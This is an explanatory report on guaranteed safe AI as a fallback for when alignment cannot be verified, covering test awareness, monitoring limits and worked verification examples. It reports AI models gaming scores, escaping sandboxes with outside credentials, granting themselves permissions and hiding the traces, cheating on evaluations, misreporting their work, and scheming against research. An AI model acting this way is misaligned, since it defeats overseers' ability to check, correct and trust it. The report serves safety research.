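# Guaranteed safe AI as a fallback when alignment cannot be verified

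## What guaranteed safe AI is and why it is proposed as a fallback

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research programmes that would let a powerful AI system act only with a checkable, quantitative guarantee of safety. For example, the guarantee might be that a plan for running a power grid has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout, given an explicit mathematical model of the grid. Leading AI developers' current plan is to use AI systems to align stronger ones, meaning to give the stronger systems the aims people want them to have. That plan fails if nobody can tell whether the result is aligned, which is part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI.

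### Using AI to align AI

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), lists the company's first priority as building an automated AI researcher and iterating with it on the alignment problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes to have this system by March 2028, and the system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Alignment research done largely by AI systems is usually called automated alignment research.

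*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how such a programme would run. Developers first build AI agents that can do empirical alignment work, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. These agents help to collect evidence about the next, more capable generation, which then helps to assess its successor. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility for the research to them. Each round has to produce an estimate of the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the next agent is not scheming. A mistake in one round carries over into later ones, because a misaligned agent would then be helping to judge the agents that follow it.

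Early trials have gone well when the work could be scored numerically. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher, a small stand-in for supervising AI that is smarter than people. The score runs from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five further days, for about $18,000. However, their best method gave no statistically significant gain on a production model, and some of the copies tried to game the scoring. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) covered ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools.

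There is no such score for whether a more capable model has the right aims. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put a model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They describe three ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent may sabotage the research. People and agents may find no solution and know that they have failed. Or the research may look convincing but contain unnoticed errors, leading people to deploy a misaligned model they believe is safe.

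A fallback would be needed if automated alignment research stalled, meaning that it no longer produced results people could evaluate well enough to trust a more capable model. Someone would have to notice the stall, so the fallback would not protect against an error that left everyone confident.

### Two meanings of "verify"

People speak of "verifying" alignment, and the word covers two quite different activities.

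In the looser sense, verifying a model's alignment means gathering evidence about its aims. Developers do this through alignment checks, such as putting the model in staged situations, paying people to attack it, or inspecting its inner workings. They can then judge how likely the model is to be aligned, but later evidence can overturn that judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave guaranteed safe AI its name, notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less informative, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities.

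Formally verifying a system means proving mathematically that it has a stated property. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the result as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program returns every possible list in the right order, including lists that nobody has tried. The proof doesn't cover anything outside the stated property, such as whether the program also sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

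Formally proving that a model is aligned is difficult because good aims are hard to state in mathematics and checking them is computationally hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property for every possible input. For simple feed-forward neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases in a reasonable time. For architectures that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Restricted systems and narrower properties may still be easy to verify.

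Guaranteed safe AI uses formal verification to prove that a system's actions will have acceptable effects, without needing to prove anything about the system's aims. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI, and that a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. This makes it a candidate for use after alignment checks have stopped working.

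### World model, safety specification and verifier

The guarantee depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions would affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is the procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

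For example, a self-driving car might be about to overtake a bus. Its world model covers the road, the weather, the car's brakes and the possible movements of drivers and pedestrians. The safety specification might require the chance of a collision during the manoeuvre to stay below one in a million. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the planned manoeuvre meets this limit. The car pulls out only if the manoeuvre passes; otherwise, a simpler backup controller keeps the car in its lane. This arrangement, in which an AI system or its output is used only after the verifier approves it, is called a gatekeeper.

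Without a world model, engineers could state rules only about the system's inputs and outputs, such as "never turn the wheel by more than 20 degrees", and not about the outcomes people care about, such as nobody getting hit. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, explained in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this world model is separate from any picture of the world the AI system itself may contain. If the two were the same, the people checking the system would have to rely on the system's own predictions of what its actions will do.

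### Formal proofs and proof checkers

A formal proof is an argument in an artificial language with fixed rules. Each line is either an axiom, which is a starting assumption that people can inspect, or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Checking requires no understanding of the subject. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. Evidence that is hard to find but easy to check is called a certificate.

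In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that people can check a proof from an AI system without knowing whether that system is aligned, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it. Engineers had long used formal proof on ordinary computers. By 2000 they were routinely checking chip designs with automated provers. Human programmers later proved properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, though this took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

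Some people who are as worried about AI as the idea's proponents reject it because a proof checker cannot verify that the axioms fit the world. The page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a literal proof of a superintelligence's good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, since the people relying on it might be wrong about how the real world works. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that writing down a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing, which also has hidden assumptions. It does not settle how accurate the written assumptions must be before a guarantee is worth acting on, which may well be the hardest part for an AI system operating in society at large.

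### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

No model predicts exactly what will happen on a street, so a world model has to represent what its builders do not know. Under Bayesian uncertainty, each possibility has a definite probability, which changes as evidence comes in. For example, if an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of drawing a red one is one half. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability. If we know only that the urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, the chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1, and a cautious person allows for the whole range.

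The difference affects which actions a verifier will approve. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the kerb as the car prepares to overtake. A collision is possible only if she steps out, in which case its chance is one in 50. A Bayesian world model that gives stepping out a probability of one in 100,000 puts the total risk at 1/100,000 × 1/50, or one in five million, which is within the limit of one in a million. A Knightian world model includes both behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the specification has to hold for each. The verifier would then reject the manoeuvre, because the risk is one in 50 if she steps out.

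Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the Knightian treatment for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and interpretable. This treatment protects against a bad guess about what people will do, but the car will often stay behind the bus when overtaking would have been harmless. If the set of possibilities is wide enough, the car will never move.

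### Origins

The paper does not present the architecture as new. It cites the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate parts for modelling the world, specifying a goal and checking a solution. A more recent source is Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, objected to picturing advanced AI as one opaque agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, some models propose many plans, independent critics compare them, and other systems execute the chosen plan in bounded steps. The work is divided by role, so very capable models could fill any of the roles. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, sketched a related scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He later replaced it with the founding thesis of Safeguarded AI, a British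 research programme.

Tegmark and Omohundro followed in September 2023 with a paper calling for hardware that would not run any program without a proof that it complies with the hardware's specification. That November, the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Tegmark and Dalrymple met Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two senior AI researchers with their own research agendas. The four realised how similar their ideas had become. Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the joint paper with Ammann, told The Cognitive Revolution that the common framework was then worked out in workshops. Seventeen authors published the paper in May 2024.

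Ammann said their shared motive was higher expectations of what safety methods should deliver, with civil engineering as the model. According to the paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the British programme changed direction in November 2025 because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. Dalrymple has left the programme for a different approach to alignment, which he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

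### Necessary route, portfolio member or fallback

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have made different claims for it, and "fallback" fits only one of them.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest claim, that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They distinguish a world in which advanced AI turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence that it is. Their claim is about the second, so an unproven system could still turn out to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for necessity in their abstract, but soften this to "may be necessary" in their conclusion. They also allow that researchers could reach a guarantee another way, by extracting a readable policy from a trained network and proving properties of that policy directly.

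The same paper calls for a portfolio of methods because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each level of danger. It recommends continuing work on methods that need few resources, such as testing, alongside work on methods that need more but give stronger assurances, and it recommends that developers use them together in layers. The two positions are compatible if testing suffices for weaker systems and only the most dangerous ones need a guarantee. Small pieces of guaranteed safe AI can also be useful within the portfolio, and the paper mentions remote kill switches and tamper-proof sensors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats quantitative verification as one research priority among many, and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

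Treating guaranteed safe AI as a fallback is a separate position, which the 2024 paper does not take. On this view, developers may continue automated alignment research in the hope that it succeeds, while others prepare guaranteed safe AI in case that research stalls. A fallback has to provide more safety than one approach in a portfolio would. After a stall nobody can vouch for the model's aims, so safety has to depend mostly on the guarantee, and a few verified kill switches would hardly be enough. The fallback also has to be ready in time. Its performance can meet a lower standard, though, because the realistic alternatives after a stall are doing without the more capable model or taking a chance on it. Critics can fairly object that a system behind a gatekeeper would be slower, narrower and more expensive than an aligned AI without such restrictions, but no such AI would be available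 then.

Whether guaranteed safe AI could fill this role depends on the answers to several questions:

- How likely is it that people will lose the ability to check the alignment of more capable models, and would they notice?
- For which tasks can anyone build a trustworthy world model and write down the harms that matter?
- Can a verifier handle systems that contain large neural networks, and can people safely let an untrusted AI produce the proofs?
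- Where proof is out of reach, are probabilistic bounds on harm good enough?
- How early would the work have to start, what should trigger the switch, and what else could people do instead?

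## Why alignment may become impossible to check in more capable models

Alignment checks lose force if a model can recognise a test, or if it produces research that people cannot judge.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester gives a model n tasks in which it could do something harmful, such as leaking a password, and it never does. Let p be the unknown probability that the model misbehaves on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value she cannot rule out satisfies

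(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tasks, she can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on at most about 1% of tasks. To support a limit of one in a million, like the one for the overtaking car, she needs about three million clean tasks. Even that limit could be too loose for a popular model, because one that carries out ten million tasks a day might still misbehave ten times a day.

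It is hard to make the tests independent. The tester could reach three million runs by running 100 scenarios 30,000 times each, but if the model has a weakness that none of the 100 scenarios touches, every run will miss it. The tasks also have to be representative, as if drawn at random from those the model will face in use, and she can't safely do that for the most serious harms.

### Models that recognise tests

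A test stops being representative if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves with probability q when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a fraction s of the tester's tasks, she will see misbehaviour at a rate of only (1 − s)q. A clean record limits this product to about 3/n, so the limit on q itself is

q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − s))

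Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, three million clean test tasks limit its failure rate on tasks it doesn't suspect to one in 40,000. That is 25 times weaker than the limit of one in a million that the same results would give if it suspected none of them. If it suspects every test, the results set no limit at all. A tester who knows the share of tests the model suspects can make up for it by running more tests, as long as the share is below 100%. But she may not know the share, because a model can suspect a test without writing anything about it.

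Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that s is 0.96, since a model can consider the possibility and still act as it would have otherwise.

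According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict.

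Anthropic also checked whether the model suspected a test without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read information from a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because nobody can correct a test result for awareness without that estimate. Awareness could even make a model look worse in tests than it would be in real use, if the model is more reckless when it believes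 that nothing around it is real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment that measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used a honeypot, a staged task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment and a very obvious hint, and peralice calls it very tentative. But in other honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. The model then cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, and closer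 inspection showed that it had also misdescribed some of its own solutions.

Developers could rely less on staged tests and more on monitoring models in real use, typically by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is getting harder too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how the auditing and monitoring of AI systems might change. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports on the institute's tests of new models since then. It finds that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

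### When a model fails the test

Developers usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because a failure reveals faults, while a model that hides its faults from testers would pass. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

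This is good evidence that alignment checks still detect some faults in frontier models, and that a company will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence that a model that passes the checks is aligned.

Developers also revise their judgements after a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the company had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

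### Grading alignment research

If AI systems do most alignment research, people have to judge the research as well as the models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed this problem in a 2025 essay. He considers the fairly modest aim of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which would not yet require people to judge the work of a superintelligence.

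Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because competent physicists wrote it in good faith. Human researchers usually have evidence of their colleagues' competence and good faith, but they have less evidence of this kind about AI systems, so they need to inspect the AI's work more closely.

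How well people can inspect AI-produced research depends on the kind of research. Work with a numerical score is the easiest to grade, as in Anthropic's trial with nine copies of Claude. Work that resembles ordinary science, such as an experiment on how a model generalises from its training, is the next easiest. Graders have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation by running another experiment. People can also grade formal proofs. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about all these kinds of research, because people have a good record of judging science and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it.

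Conceptual research is much harder to grade. Carlsmith uses the term for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle, such as a theory of what makes a system an agent or an overall argument that a model is safe. People can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record in comparable fields, such as philosophy and futurism, is weak. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. AI assistants could help by splitting a judgement into smaller ones or by debating each other, but these methods have limits. For example, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained workers could use them to assess new research in string theory.

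He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Those systems could then run many experiments on how to supervise and inspect AI, which would make it easier to trust them with conceptual work. But he accepts that the safety argument for even these first systems is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. If automated alignment research stalls, it may well be at this step, because researchers can't agree on what many sound experiments imply about the next model.

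In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research*, readers disputed whether experiments help as much as Carlsmith thinks. One pointed out that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI system identifies in a paper, but nobody can confirm its report that there are no gaps. Carlsmith replied that other sciences have the same difficulty, so companies will work on it anyway. Another reader argued that developers who misjudge an idea for making AI more capable can try again, but a mistake about alignment might be permanent. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

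AI systems already exploit weak grading. The UK institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated at least once, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. The institute does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but it warns that cheating is especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research.

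Scheming makes the problem worse. A scheming model might sabotage its research or hold back its best work, and it could also distort the evidence about the process, for example by behaving well whenever someone studies it. Apollo Research's *science of scheming* describes how a competent schemer would do its job while favouring research directions that make future systems harder to oversee. The schemer would have a plausible reason for each choice, so reviewers who examined any one decision would find nothing wrong.

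Carlsmith concludes that people could use possible schemers only for work they can check very thoroughly, which favours experiments and formal methods over conceptual research. He regards this as a dangerous, temporary measure, and says developers heading for it should first look for another plan, such as holding back on more capable models.

### Safety methods that fail together

Developers hope to make up for weak safety methods by combining several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that how well this works depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten methods, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all the methods fail under the same conditions.

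Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared failures, but a small overlap is enough to invalidate a risk estimate that assumes independence. Suppose ten methods each fail one time in ten, and one time in a hundred a shared cause, such as a model that hides its aims, makes all ten fail at once. The chance of disaster is then at least one in a hundred, and adding another method with the same weakness does not lower that minimum.

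Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, including early deception, sudden jumps in capability and collusion between AI systems. The easiest techniques to use are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all of their weaknesses, partly because they all depend on judging an answer being much easier than producing one. Debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations have more complementary weaknesses. Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, is vulnerable to few of the seven conditions, but developers may be unwilling to accept the likely loss of capability.

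The analysis is theoretical and presented as exploratory. It covers ways of aligning models, not safety evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluations. A model that recognises when people are watching could distort staged tests, monitoring and interviews at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore uses more than tests to argue that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also draws on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the current ones. This evidence depends less on what a model does while someone is watching. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

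Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. A fallback is most useful if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the methods it replaces. Guaranteed safe AI has an advantage here because a proof about a system's effects doesn't depend on the system behaving honestly in tests. But Dung and Mai note that mathematical guarantees can fail in other ways. The formal definition of safety may be too narrow and permit a catastrophe, or the system may perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

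### Why alignment may stay checkable

Interpretability might reveal what a model's behaviour doesn't show. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked. It then removed the traces and described this as tidying up, which looked harmless from the outside. Anthropic's researchers found that internal representations of concealment were active at the time, and a tool that translates internal activity into words labelled the removal "cleanup to avoid detection".

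Catching one concealed act doesn't show how many others the tools miss. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish the user's task, so the case is also weak evidence about whether the tools would expose a model with hidden aims. Developers could also ruin the method by overusing it. Dung and Mai warn that changing a model's internal representations during training may teach it to deceive more effectively.

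Better training might make test awareness harmless. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the 3/n rule applies again to any representative set of tasks. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency in its written principles. There is also some evidence that greater capability does not inevitably lead to cheating. In the UK institute's study of five models, the more capable ones did not cheat more often, and the institute attributed the differences in cheating mainly to training.

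It's hard to confirm that a model is consistent, though, because testers need situations that the model is confident are not tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure, but it does not think realistic tests are enough on their own.

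A third reason for optimism is that capability may grow gradually. If each model closely resembles the one before, experience with the old model is evidence about the new one. Carlsmith thinks the models of 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming. If AIs that match expert human researchers arrive soon, he expects them to be built in similar ways, so they may not be scheming either.

This reasoning is weaker if small changes add up unnoticed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its earlier safety argument instead of writing a new one. It accepted that the model's greater capabilities had weakened some supporting claims, but kept its conclusions because it considered them well supported in other ways. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but fears that developers who dismiss each small change will keep relying on an argument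 after it has stopped being credible.

Given these points, it is far from certain that developers will permanently lose the ability to check alignment. The points are less reassuring about the period when capability grows fastest, because developers would then have the least time to improve their tools.

### "Not yet verified" and "cannot be verified"

A model's alignment is not yet verified if developers lack enough evidence but know how to get it. It cannot be verified if no check available to them would settle the question, however long they continued. Test awareness can lead to either situation. If a model suspects a test 96% of the time, developers can in principle run 25 times as many tests to get the same number that it doesn't suspect. If it always suspects a test and behaves well as a result, more tests of the same kind won't show whether it is aligned.

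Whether a model's alignment can be verified depends on the methods available, and a new interpretability tool might succeed where behavioural tests fail. Alignment properties are undecidable in general, but this does not mean they are impossible to verify for a particular model.

If a model has not yet been verified, developers can delay its release and finish checking it. If it cannot be verified, delay helps only if someone invents a better check in the meantime, and otherwise developers need a way to use the model without trusting its aims. The two situations can look the same for months, because in both cases developers have a capable model and too little evidence that it is aligned. One way to tell them apart is to see whether further work reduces disagreement among people who examine the same model.

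Alignment does not yet seem impossible to check in the models of late 2026. Testers still find faults in them, and even a small outside experiment could measure how much the suspicion of being tested changed one model's behaviour.

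## What a safety guarantee states and how it is used

A safety guarantee states that if the world behaves as a given model describes, the chance that a particular system causes a specified kind of harm stays below a numerical limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares such limits to the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

### The formal definition

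Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition in an appendix. The right-hand column applies it to a power grid, the example used in the rest of this section.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | A rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action | An AI controller for the grid |
| World model, m | A function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation | The chances that the grid becomes stressed or blacks out |
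| Safety specification, ψ | A function that gives each pair of policy and world model a score from 0 to 1 | The lowest probability, over the whole set, of getting through 24 hours without a blackout |
| Verifier, V | An algorithm that calculates or estimates the score ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values | A worst-case calculation |
| Permissible set | The results that people are willing to accept | Scores of 0.999 or higher |

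The four parts π, m, ψ and V together count as a guaranteed safe AI system if V(π, m) falls in the permissible set.

The world model returns a set of distributions to represent both Bayesian uncertainty within each distribution and Knightian uncertainty about which distribution is correct. If the set has only one member, the model is purely Bayesian.

The verifier also returns a set of possible scores, because the exact score is often too hard to compute. It might establish only that the score lies between 0.9992 and 0.9999, which is enough if every value in that range is acceptable.

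These formulas don't require the model to resemble the world. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of an engineer who proves a bouncing ball safe and then renames the file "car". The proof is still valid, but it doesn't make any car safer. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add the requirement, in words, that the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

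### Outcomes in the world, and an AI that stays opaque

The specification scores a policy together with a world model, so it can refer to blackouts and injuries as well as to the system's outputs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the British programme, Dalrymple (2024) accepts that rules about inputs and outputs are enough for some properties, such as the system's answer staying the same when an input changes very slightly.

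*Containment Verification* (2026) shows what engineers can prove without modelling the outside world. Its method assumes that the AI might produce any output, and proves that the software around the AI blocks every forbidden action. The proof holds however capable the AI becomes, but it covers only events at the boundary between the AI and everything else. For a power grid, such a proof could show that the AI never sends commands to a nuclear plant, but not that the commands it is allowed to send will keep electricity flowing to customers.

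Judging outcomes requires knowing what the AI will do, but not why. Engineers can analyse the whole policy before using it, since even a large neural network is a mathematical function whose possible outputs can in principle be bounded. Alternatively, they can check each action or plan as it is proposed, regardless of what kind of system produced it.

People need to understand the world model because they must judge whether it is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be easier in many cases than understanding the AI. They give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. They say only experience will show whether understanding the world model is easier in a particular field.

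### A power grid over one day

Suppose that a grid is in one of three states each hour: normal, stressed or blackout. With the AI controller in charge, engineers believe that:

- a normal grid becomes stressed in the next hour with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and otherwise stays normal;
- a stressed grid blacks out in the next hour with a probability between 0 and 0.001, and otherwise returns to normal.

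The engineers don't know where in these ranges the true values lie, and the values may change from hour to hour. The grid is normal now, and the engineers want to limit the chance of a blackout in the next 24 hours.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey methods for problems of this kind. The usual approach is to imagine an opponent, called "nature", who picks the most harmful values that the ranges allow. The calculation works backwards from the end of the day. Let N(h) be the worst-case chance of a blackout within the next h hours if the grid is normal now, and S(h) the same chance if it is stressed now. With no time left there is no risk, so N(0) and S(0) are both 0. For longer periods,

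N(h) = p × S(h − 1) + (1 − p) × N(h − 1)

S(h) = q + (1 − q) × N(h − 1)

where p is the chance of becoming stressed and q is the chance that a stressed grid blacks out. A stressed grid is never in less danger than a normal one, so the worst values are the highest ones, p = 0.02 and q = 0.001.

N(1) is 0, because the grid has to become stressed before it can black out. N(2) is 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. N(3) is 0.0000396, and continuing in this way gives N(24) ≈ 0.00045, or 4.5 in 10,000. As a quick check, in the worst case the grid begins each of the last 23 hours stressed with a probability of about 0.0196, and 23 × 0.0196 × 0.001 is also about 0.00045.

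The controller therefore meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not one of 1 in 10,000. The result covers all of the infinitely many combinations of values in the two ranges, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

A controller that fails the stricter limit may still be safe. If q is really 0, there will never be a blackout. The controller fails because the engineers can't rule out a risk above the limit, so they could pass by learning more about the grid. For example, if they could show that q is at most 0.0002, the worst case would fall to 0.9 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, showing this by watching the grid would take 15,000 stressed hours without a blackout. Since only 1% or 2% of hours are stressed, that would take roughly 90 to 170 years. The engineers would have to rely instead on data from many similar grids, or on an understanding of what causes blackouts.

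The guarantee also depends heavily on the period it covers. At the worst-case values, the risk grows from 4.5 in 10,000 over a day to about 16% over a year. Over unlimited time, the ranges allow anything from no risk of a blackout (if q is always 0) to certainty of one (if q is always 0.001). *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that ranges starting at zero generally make long-run properties harder to verify, because the problem becomes a game against nature. Limiting the guarantee to a day avoids this difficulty.

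### When the model is wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that the true values lie within the engineers' ranges. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose that in each step the model goes wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it stays right for n steps is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system provably meets its specification relative to the model, it will meet it in the real world with at least this probability.

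For the grid, n is 24. A cautious engineer can assume that any error in the model would cause a blackout, and add the chance of an error to the 4.5 in 10,000 she has already calculated.

| Chance of model error per hour (ε) | Added risk over 24 hours | Total risk | Within 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 0.00001 | 2.4 in 10,000 | 6.9 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 24 in 10,000 | About 28 in 10,000 | No |

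The largest ε that still meets the looser limit is about 0.000023 per hour, so the engineers have to be confident that the model will go wrong less than about once in five years of continuous use. That confidence is hard to justify for a model of a grid whose customers keep buying electric cars and solar panels.

The total is an upper bound, since many errors in a model are harmless. But no proof can supply the value of ε, so it has to come from the model's record and expert judgement, the kinds of evidence that a guarantee was supposed to improve on.

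The formula is also a poor fit for mistakes present from the start. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance they left out something important, such as an attacker inside the control network. If they count that omission as a blackout too, it alone adds ten times the looser limit. Better proofs about the existing model would not reduce this risk.

### The gatekeeper workflow

In Dalrymple's proposed workflow, people first build the world model and the specification. Grid experts would do this with help from AI systems of roughly human ability, and people would review every change before it took effect. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, why most of the human effort belongs at this stage. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, the specification and the assumptions become the main things people still have to trust.

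An AI system then looks for a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. This system can be much more capable than people, because nobody has to accept its result on trust. If the controller fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, a situation in which the controller breaks the limit. Developers can add this situation to the controller's training and try again. Finding a certificate is the hardest step when the controller is a large neural network.

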